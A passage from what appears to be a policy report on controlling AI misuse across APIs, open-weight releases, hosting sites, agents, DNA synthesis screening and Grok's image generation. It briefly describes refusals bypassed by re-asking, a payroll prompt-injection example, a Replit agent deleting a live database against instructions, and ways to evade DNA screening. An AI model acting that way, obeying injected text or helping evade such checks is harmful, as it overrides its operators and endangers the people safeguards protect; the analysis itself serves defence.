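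### The dispute over identity checks

A know-your-customer rule could require developers to verify who is behind each account. This would help distinguish a security tester from a thief when both send the same prompts. It would also make it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban, and give investigators a verified identity to start from.

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued against broad rules of this kind. Its example compares a security team working for a rural hospital system with a ransomware crew, which extorts money by locking victims' files. If a developer relies on what customers disclose about themselves, criminals will lie, so the rule would sort customers more by how honest their answers are than by whether they are criminals.

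Cato also doubts that regulators can define risky cyber work. Penetration testing, research on flaws and routine patching could all count, and a developer facing penalties for failing to report someone would report every borderline case. Cato points to the US Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By its account, the regime cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, or about one for every 100,000 reports. That figure probably understates the benefit, because it leaves out investigations by other agencies and any crimes the rules deterred, but it is a fair warning about collecting more reports than anyone can use.

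Bank customers learned to avoid reporting by splitting large deposits into amounts below the threshold. AI users could more easily split their work across accounts and providers, or they could run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

Cato objects to the records on privacy grounds. They would describe thousands of companies' security work and show which systems have weaknesses, so anyone who stole them would have a list of targets. Researchers and journalists who ask how attacks work might also stop asking if they knew the government could read their questions. Cato would first try tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices, but it accepts identity checks when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

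Tiered verification extends that exception to a somewhat larger group. Suppose a service has 10 million users and 20,000 of them want help writing exploits. If each check takes half an hour, checking those 20,000 would take 10,000 hours, while checking everyone would take 5 million hours. The other 9.98 million could still ask general questions about security without proving who they are, which answers much of the objection about speech.

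Tiers also make lying less of a problem, because the developer can ask someone other than the customer for evidence. The hospital could confirm that it hired the testers, and the ransomware crew would have to forge that confirmation or compromise a real customer's account. The developer can limit the privacy risk of these checks by recording that a check succeeded, deleting the documents and keeping identity records apart from prompts. It would still have to monitor verified customers, since confirming someone's identity doesn't show what they will do later.

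Access tiers mainly disadvantage capable people without an institution behind them, such as students, independent researchers and small firms in countries the developer considers risky. They may have to wait for access that a large company gets quickly. A developer should therefore accept several kinds of evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws, and explain its rejections.

Cato's objections are persuasive against checking every user. Ansari notes that identity checks for training deal with large customers and long jobs, while an API receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them from software. Tiered checks look worthwhile for a few dangerous abilities as long as the model is much better at them than any model people can download, but once a free model can do the same work, the checks mostly inconvenience honest people.

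### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can help close that gap by distillation, which means training its own model on answers from the API. The copy won't match the original in everything, but it can acquire some of the same abilities without any of the checks around the original.

Copying a model through its API is hard to detect because each question may be harmless. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A developer can find better evidence by comparing accounts, for example when similar lists of questions come from thousands of accounts or when thousands of accounts share payment details.

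Rate limits and identity checks make copying slower and more expensive. A developer can also lower the quality of what a copier collects. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 sent Opus 4.8 certain requests that looked like distillation, as it did with risky questions about biology and hacking. This works only if a classifier recognises the attempt, but ordinary questions about programming or mathematics can also make good training data. Banning the accounts stops further collection, but the copier keeps the answers it has. If it trains a model on them and publishes the weights, anyone can run that model without an account.

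## What can still be controlled once model weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can run a copy without the developer's API controls. Deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies other people have downloaded. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

The model still has its trained refusals, but these may not stop even someone who doesn't know how to remove them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past this by asking a few more times. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was more compliant. In joint tests by AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI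 Standards and Innovation, it helped develop exploits and carry out attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder.

### How long closed models stay ahead

A control that exists only on closed models can keep an ability from the public only until an open-weight model has it too. Epoch AI and AISI have both estimated how long that takes.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
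|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. The four-month lag in May corresponded to 8 points on this index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag Epoch AI measured the previous October corresponded to 7 points, so the gap has hardly changed.

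AISI's hacking estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and the simulated network had no defenders.

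AISI's figures suggest that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models is narrowing. The later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* doesn't confirm this, but it isn't evidence that the gap has widened again either, because the two organisations use different tests. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

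Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers in September 2026. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking ability between January and April 2027. A hospital that needs three months to pass vetting and train its staff would then have one to four months to repair its systems before attackers had a comparable model without the safeguards. The lag helps defenders only if they get access early, and each month of delay in approving them leaves one month less for repairs.

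### Hugging Face and its next owner

Most people get open-weight models from a hosting site, which gives the site some influence over who uses them. The site can gate a model, so that users have to log in and accept its terms or wait for the developer's approval. It can label a model as unsuitable for some audiences or leave it out of search results. It can scan uploads for malware and for exact copies of files it has banned, though changing a few weights defeats an exact match. It can also remove a model, which stops new downloads from that site.

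Hugging Face has by far the greatest reach. Nvidia figures reported by Fortune (2026) put its users at over 18 million and its collection at over 3 million models, along with half a million datasets and a million applications. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue. About $1 billion of this is to retain staff, and the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it (The Energy Mag, *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*).

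Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain open and that developers would not have to use Nvidia's chips, according to DW. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) still expects ownership to give Nvidia an incentive to favour itself over competitors. That incentive could also affect safety, because Nvidia would be judging its own uploads and deciding whether to remove models that help sell its chips. Nvidia contributes more models to the site than anyone else, and it gains when people download more models because they usually run them on its chips. It has also warned that government restrictions on open-source AI and on Chinese models could hurt its business.

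Huang has argued that Nvidia's resources could improve safety and model evaluation at Hugging Face, and he may be right. Regulators could make this easier to check by asking the site to publish how many models it removes, why, and how quickly.

### The models of real people on Civitai

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, shows what a host can achieve by removing models. A user can train a small adapter for a general image model such as Stable Diffusion on photographs of one person, then use it to make realistic pictures of that person in any situation the user describes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that training such an adapter took as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

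Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by December 2024. In a separate set of about 2,000 models of real people from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Some of the people labelled as celebrities were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. They found no sign in the models' descriptions that the people depicted had consented.

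Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, but its rule covered only what visitors could see on the site, so a model that could produce such images was allowed if its sample pictures were not explicit. Users could also post public requests for new work and offer rewards for it. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and confirmed that 323 asked for depictions of real people. Some of those 323 asked for explicit images, which Civitai's policies prohibited.

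Civitai tightened its content rules in 2025, mostly because of card payment processors. In April, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. It still lost its card processor, and card payments stopped on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company attributed the ban partly to new laws in the United States and Europe.

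### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders short notice before it removed the models, and users made copies in that time. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they organised on the chat service Discord and moved over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The true share was probably lower, because users were adding almost 2,400 models a month by the end of 2024. However, the users who made copies may have saved the most popular models first. A site planning a similar ban could block public downloads immediately and let uploaders retrieve only their own files.

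The first round of new rules had already displaced some models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting sites for image models whose makers advertised a use that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, such as making explicit images or copying copyrighted characters. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, many of its models appeared on CivArchive, a site that publishes no content rules. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

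CivArchive mostly links to files held elsewhere, so it depends on companies that do have rules. For about a quarter of the CivArchive models in the study, at least one link led to a file on Hugging Face. These files all came from just 424 Hugging Face accounts. Hugging Face could break many of the links by reviewing those accounts, although the archivists could open new accounts or move the files again.

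It is hard to tell how many models of real people are still available. Wang and colleagues found only 935 across all eight sites in data up to May 2026, far fewer than the 34,439 found by Hawkins and colleagues, but the methods differed. Wang and colleagues searched by keyword, while Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a particular tag. Wang and colleagues also found only 621 harmful models of any kind on Hugging Face, where 404 Media had reported 5,000. Hugging Face may have removed many of those models, or the search may have missed files with uninformative names.

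The ban almost certainly made these models harder to find, which matters because most people who want such pictures would rather download a model than train one. But it couldn't affect the copies people already had, and anyone with a suitable computer can train a replacement in an afternoon.

Sites do better when they look for a problem before anyone complains. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic images of minors. On Hugging Face, they found almost 200 models of real people despite a rule against publishing content without the consent of those it depicts. Hugging Face seemed to act mainly on reports, which leaves reporting to people who may not know that a model of them exists.

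### What payment companies can and can't do

Pressure from payment companies worked on Civitai after years of criticism had not, because the site needed the revenue. Payment companies can also affect several sites at once. Some of Civitai's users moved to a competitor, Tensor.Art, which announced its own restrictions on depicting real celebrities in July 2025, also under pressure from payment companies.

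Card companies' influence comes from the site's income rather than from what model makers earn. In the data Hawkins and colleagues collected, all the models tagged "Celebrity" had received a total of about $1,500 in tips, or 4 cents per model, so most of the makers evidently weren't motivated by tips. Card companies would have little influence over an archive that volunteers run for free, because it has little income to cut off.

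Payment companies are also unaccountable censors. The April rules covered fictional content that is legal in many countries, and a site that loses its card processor may have no court or regulator to appeal to. A law against distributing sexual deepfake models would be slower, but it would let lawmakers define the offence and give people a way to challenge mistakes.

### Renting the hardware

Many users of open-weight models never download them. Wang and colleagues found two companies whose APIs offered 3,930 of the harmful image models, about 16% of the total. Such companies can refuse a model or a request without anyone's help. Civitai's own image generator once relied on a company called OctoML, which ran it on AWS servers. 404 Media reported that OctoML executives said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". After the report, Civitai and OctoML introduced new measures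 against abuse. Ansari points out that filters like these can survive fine-tuning because they run outside the model.

The more memory a model needs, the more people have to go through such a company. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion weights, needs 235 × 4 / 8 = 117.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. That would take at least five graphics cards of the kind that can train a celebrity adapter. A model with a trillion weights would need 500 gigabytes, or at least 21 such cards. A hobbyist can keep some of the weights in ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

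Most people who wanted to use the trillion-weight model would therefore have to rent computing power. Seven H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the model. That is less than 1% of the 758 H100s that trigger the November chip rule, so export controls wouldn't affect these users, but a host or cloud company could at least suspend their accounts.

This advantage doesn't last long either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier or less. Combining this with the lag for hacking gives a rough timetable for a new ability, assuming that hacking follows the general pattern:

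| Months since a closed model first had the ability | Who can use it | Where a control can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 6 | Customers of a few developers | The developers' APIs |
| About 6 to 12 | Also anyone who can rent or buy several large chips | Inference hosts and cloud companies, for those who rent |
| After about 12 | Also owners of a good gaming computer | Hosting sites, for new downloads only |

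The table assumes that somebody publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

### Why publish weights at all?

Releasing model weights is permanent, which makes it dangerous but is also one of its main benefits. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access to the model the same day. No developer or government could have switched off an open-weight model on a customer's own servers in that way. AISI notes that the supplier of such a model can't change or discontinue it once it is in use, which helps a hospital that has spent months testing one version.

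A hospital can also run the model without sending patients' records to another company. This benefits safety as well as privacy, since records that never leave the building can't leak from an API provider's logs.

Outside researchers need weights for some of the most useful safety work. An API lets them see a model's answers, but with the weights they can study the calculations behind those answers and test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on this kind of access.

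Open-weight models are often cheap too. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at its advertised price, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. The lower price makes it easier for a small charity to check its software for flaws, but it is also available to criminals.

### Does another release make much difference?

People who defend open release often argue that a model adds little to what attackers can already get from closed models, older open-weight models and the internet. Whether this claim about marginal risk holds depends on what one compares the release with.

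Closed models are a poor baseline for judging the risk of open-weight models when their safeguards work. Most people can't use Mythos 5.1 to write an exploit, so its ability to write one doesn't make an equally capable open-weight model harmless. But AISI has repeatedly got past the safeguards of closed models, so a fair comparison would count how often attackers get useful help from the closed model before its developer notices and bans them.

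Older open-weight models are a better comparison, but using them can hide a gradual increase in attackers' productivity. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more productive than the one before, every developer can truthfully claim that its own model made little difference, yet attackers end up 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times as productive as they were at the start.

Image models provide some evidence that a new release can matter even when similar models are already available. Stable Diffusion had been public for two years when Black Forest Labs released a better image model, Flux, in August 2024. Uploads to Civitai of models that depict celebrities jumped that month. Hawkins and colleagues found that 29% of the Flux adaptations they examined depicted real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion adaptations. Civitai was already growing, so the timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the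 increase.

In hacking, the 2024 judgment that open models added little marginal risk now looks out of date. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's source code is public, so an attacker can read a fix and work out the flaw before users receive the update. Skilled people could already do this by hand, but the model makes it faster and cheaper, and no company can cut off someone running it privately.

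The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* presents two views of whether defenders gain more than attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in that July. Papadatos thinks this argument is overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos also thinks developers shouldn't release the weights of models with dangerous abilities.

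Both can be right about different targets. A company like Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack. A small hospital may run equipment that its staff aren't allowed to update, so it would gain much less from the same release. In biology, defenders might need years to make a vaccine that an attacker could get around much sooner, which makes the argument for open defence weaker still.

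### Slowing down a release

Since nobody can undo a release, the developer's decision beforehand is the strongest control left, and it can be made in stages. A developer can first offer the model through an API for a few months and see how people misuse it. It can then give the weights to selected security teams and researchers, who can fine-tune the model as an attacker would. The developer publishes the weights last and can stop at any earlier stage. A tester could leak a copy, so the early group should be small.

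Outside tests should also come early enough to affect the decision to release the weights. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way as the other open-weight models once Moonshot had published its weights. By then, AISI could use the results to warn defenders but not to prevent the release. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities has a similar gap, since it covers certain closed models but not, so far, open ones, according to The Next Web. The omission is odd because a mistake with a closed model is much easier to correct.

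US rules on release wouldn't bind the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The United States could still restrict what American hosting sites and cloud companies offer, but this would send users to foreign ones such as China's ModelScope. A developer also achieves little by delaying release when a competitor has already published an equally capable model. Developers have the most reason to wait when their model would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time, but that is also when publishing brings the most attention.

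## What can only applications and real-world platforms prevent?

Someone who uses an open-weight model to choose staff, move money or order DNA still has to act through an employer, a bank or a laboratory supplier. These organisations can see how the model's output is used, which its developer usually can't, and some harms are recognisable only at that stage.

### The same ranking in a warehouse and an office

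Suppose a model ranks job applicants by how likely they are to be able to lift heavy boxes. A warehouse could probably defend using that ranking. If an office used the same ranking, it would exclude more women than men for no reason connected with the job, and US discrimination law can prohibit that even if nobody intended it.

The developer can still run some tests, such as submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. But the employer can record things the developer doesn't know: who applies for a particular job, how high a score they need, and whether the people hired turn out to be good at the work.

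Say 600 men and 400 women apply, and the employer interviews 180 of the men (30%) and 80 of the women (20%). The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. US regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a rough warning sign. With this many applicants, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The employer can then look for the cause. The tool may be marking applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among mothers.

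*Mapping AI Policy* describes this as a main advantage of regulating deployers, because a regulator can set a limit on measured bias and check real results against it. But somebody still has to choose the measure, and the primer cites at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. If 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants hold a licence that the job requires, a tool that shortlists exactly the licence holders makes no mistakes but fails the four-fifths test. The tool's results also need to be compared with those of the human recruiters it replaced, who had biases of their own.

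Small employers often can't use this test because a single decision can change the result. If 12 men and 8 women apply and the firm interviews 4 men and 2 women, the women's interview rate is 0.75 times the men's. Interviewing one more woman would raise that ratio above 1. The tool's vendor could combine results from hundreds of small customers, but only if those customers send back their hiring decisions.

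Even large employers may not publish what they find. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18, so an applicant usually can't find out whether anyone has tested the tool. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it leaves them a lot of room to decide whether their tools are covered.

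The company that runs a companion chatbot can see that a 14-year-old talks to it for four hours every night, while the developer of the underlying model may see only separate requests. The company can add breaks or session limits, much as UK gambling sites must remind players how long they have been playing. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that the companies suspected of causing psychological harm often have sole control of the data needed to measure it.

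### Limiting what an agent can do

A payroll agent might read timesheets, calculate wages and send payment orders to a bank. A dishonest employee could use a timesheet comment to tell the agent to send everyone's wages to a new account. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, can work because a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. The model may not follow the comment, but the company shouldn't have to rely on that. The company can restrict what the agent can do, regardless of the model's output.

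| Type of limit | Example for the payroll agent | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | It can read timesheets and draft payments but can't change employees' bank details | The application and the payroll software; the operating system for files and network access |
| Credentials | It has its own login, which expires after an hour, instead of a manager's password | The payroll service or bank that issues the login |
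| Spending | It can't exceed the usual monthly wage bill | The bank |
| Irreversible actions | A person approves each new payee, and the first payment waits 24 hours | The application for the approval, the bank for the delay |

The spending limit should cover the total as well as each payment. With a cap of $5,000 per payment and no other limit, an agent could make 100 payments of $4,900, or $490,000 in total.

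The application has the most information about the agent's task, so it is the best place to decide which actions need a person's approval. But a flaw in the application could disable its checks. The bank's limits would still hold, although the bank knows less about why the company is making a payment. The operating system can keep the agent away from other files and websites, but it can't distinguish a correct payment from a fraudulent one. The strictest limits therefore belong with the tool provider, outside the software that runs the agent.

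Instructions alone aren't enough to keep an AI agent from doing damage. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, even though the customer had told it not to make any changes. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if the agent ignores its instructions again.

The most direct evidence on how widely deployers use such limits comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It estimated that 80% of tool calls made through Anthropic's API came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. These figures are rough because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and couldn't see safeguards inside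 its customers' own systems. They also don't show whether the limits would have stopped anything.

Human approval can become a weaker safeguard as people get used to an agent. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. Still, a company that relies on approval should probably require it only for the few actions that can't be undone, so that people don't learn to click "yes" automatically.

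Companies that build AI agents publish little about the agents' safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) reviewed 30 agents and found that only four of the 13 most autonomous had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. A small firm that buys an agent may lack both the documents and the staff to judge its settings, so safe defaults would help it more than a long list of options.

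Separate logins also help outside platforms recognise agents. *Mapping AI Policy* describes Zittrain's proposal that agents carry identifying credentials, similar to licence plates, so that a shop could look more closely when an agent orders sensitive goods. This would work for honest companies' agents, but someone with bad intentions could run an agent without credentials and have it pose as a person.

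### How a DNA company screens an order

Customers send DNA synthesis companies a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Someone who used AI to plan a biological weapon might need such a company to turn the plan into something physical. The US government's 2024 screening framework calls screening "an effective, targeted measure" against misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology (quoted in the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*).

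The company first checks who the customer is. Its software then compares sections of the sequence, and the proteins they would produce, with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. The software checks proteins because many DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If it finds a close match, a specialist reviews the order and may ask what it is for. A vaccine laboratory, for example, can supply its biosafety approval. If the customer has no convincing explanation, the company refuses the order. The framework also requires providers to report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records of orders and protect their information, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

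Most alarms are probably false, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones and very few customers are malicious. But a DNA company can have a person investigate an alarm more easily than a chatbot provider can, because the order takes days to make and the customer often belongs to an institution that can confirm the work.

### How much DNA screening catches

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has estimated that its members, who agree to screen both orders and customers, account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But an attacker won't choose a supplier in proportion to its capacity. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 95% of dangerous orders, they would stop 76% of dangerous orders placed with random suppliers. An attacker who tried five random suppliers, with independent results, would have a 75% chance of getting at least one order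 through. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would need only one attempt. Because a refused attacker can try another supplier, reporting refused orders matters as much as refusing them.

Two tests of real screening systems found weaknesses. With the FBI's approval, a team under the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The team was trying to evade the checks, so the result doesn't measure how often screening fails on ordinary orders, but simple evasion clearly worked. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that they no longer closely resembled the originals. Some screening tools missed many of the new versions. After software updates, the tools caught an average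 of 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers assessed the proteins only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

An attacker can also get around the checks by ordering very short pieces of DNA. The 2024 framework initially covered sequences of at least 200 letters, with the minimum due to fall to 50 in October 2026. Laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, and then the machine or its manufacturer has to do the screening. An attacker who steals a pathogen from a laboratory doesn't need to order any DNA.

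Attackers could also use other people to conceal their involvement. If a DNA company refuses a customer, he might pay a student to place the order for him. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests that gig-work platforms should let workers turn down suspicious tasks without penalty and give them a way to report those tasks.

### Is DNA screening compulsory?

The United States published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI made screening a condition of federal research funding. The condition applied only to researchers who bought DNA with that funding, so it never covered the whole market.

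Even that condition is now uncertain. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service couldn't determine whether they had, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* treats the funding requirement as revoked, but ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department web page, still says an update will come once a new framework is available.

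AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* supports a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would go much further. It would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers, with audits and simulated attacks to test whether the screening works. In June 2026 a group of life scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers called on Congress to make screening mandatory.

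The UK's screening guidance of October 2024 relies on voluntary cooperation. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would make screening a legal duty if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Until screening is mandatory, careful suppliers are at a disadvantage because they pay for checks that their competitors can skip. The simulated attacks in the Cotton–Klobuchar bill look especially valuable given how many suppliers shipped the influenza fragments.

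### Grok's nine days

DNA screening happens before a company ships anything, but the social network X acted on Grok's image editing only after the harm had begun. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owned X. Users could reply to someone's photograph on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, traced the surge to 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, using a broader definition that included men and children, estimated just over 3 million sexualised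 images.

The Center's figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children is also an estimate, scaled up from 101 found in a random sample of 20,000 images. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center's definition of "sexualised" included revealing clothing such as swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the figure as a minimum count of such material. Even a much lower number would be very serious.

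Grok posted more than 20,000 images an hour, too many for human moderators to keep up with. Reviewing all 4.4 million images at ten seconds each would have taken over 12,000 hours. The practical time to stop the images was before Grok posted them.

### Who acted, and what changed

Governments put pressure on X before it changed Grok. India's IT ministry ordered X to fix the chatbot on 2 January, and the UK's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline for a reply. On 8 January X made its first major change, limiting Grok's image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Paying users could still make the same kinds of images. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures for free.

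Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Two days later X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). This time X restricted the content. *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, noted reports that the restriction covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok Assistant inside X, and that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make swimwear images of real people the next morning.

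Grok's public replies did improve. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of 20,000 images that Grok posted around the end of December. An AI Forensics update put the share below 10% on 13 and 14 January. X announced its block only on the 14th, so it may have introduced some unannounced safeguards earlier.

Apple also pressured the companies in private. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) described a letter to US senators, obtained by NBC News, in which Apple said it had found that the X and Grok apps both violated its rules. Apple said it had demanded a plan for better moderation, rejected the first fix and threatened to remove Grok. 9to5Mac added that Apple then decided X had largely solved its problems, but rejected Grok again before approving a later version.

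It isn't clear whether Apple or X acted first. MacRumors credits Apple with instigating the changes, but the published accounts give only January as the date of Apple's first contact. Apple's threat was strong because losing the App Store would have cut Grok off from new iPhone users. But an app store reviews a copy of the app, while the image model runs on xAI's servers and can change without a new review. Apple also doesn't control what people do on Grok's website.

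App stores themselves don't always catch apps for making fake nudes. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026) cites an investigation that found dozens of them in Apple's and Google's stores.

### What the curbs left open

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 3 February 2026) reported on tests by nine Reuters journalists. Grok still made sexualised images of people, sometimes after the journalists had said that the person didn't consent. A model usually can't verify consent, but in those cases it had been told there was none. This was therefore a failure of the application, which already had the information it needed to detect the misuse.

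Ofcom reported in October that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had restricted revealing images of real people in the standalone Grok service around the time the investigation opened. The Reuters tests suggest that those restrictions had gaps. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone service because UK law doesn't fully cover chatbots. The company later blocked pornographic images in that service for users with UK internet addresses. Ofcom still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law.

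The EU's case was also open in December, when a new EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. X must assess the risks of its service every year under the Digital Services Act, but Vergnolle found that none of its three reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the new ban or better enforcement of existing rules. The episode somewhat supports her doubts, since X made its main changes within two weeks of the surge and the regulators had reached no decision months later. But their investigations may have helped push X to act, even without a decision.

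### Images on sites that don't cooperate

Unlike Grok's operator, an anonymous message board may have no customers, no app in Apple's store and no reputation to protect. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a non-commercial community on 4chan that makes and shares fake nudes. MrDeepFakes, a once-popular site for such material, charged for custom work and limited its targets to celebrities, a limit that 4chan's users don't have.

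According to the paper, research has overlooked the shift towards targeting private individuals because their images are scattered, reach fewer people and attract little public attention. Waiting for reports fails victims who never learn that the material exists, as it does on Hugging Face. App stores and payment companies have little power over people who share pictures for free on a website. A commercial service can refuse to make a picture, but no company has that chance when someone makes it on their own computer.

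## How should legal duties be divided along the chain?

When two companies can each make a product safer, a legal duty on one changes the other's incentive to do so. A software firm may test its hospital chatbot less if the law makes the model's developer responsible for errors, and the developer may do less to prevent errors if it knows the firm must fix any that remain.

### A rule that makes the product less safe

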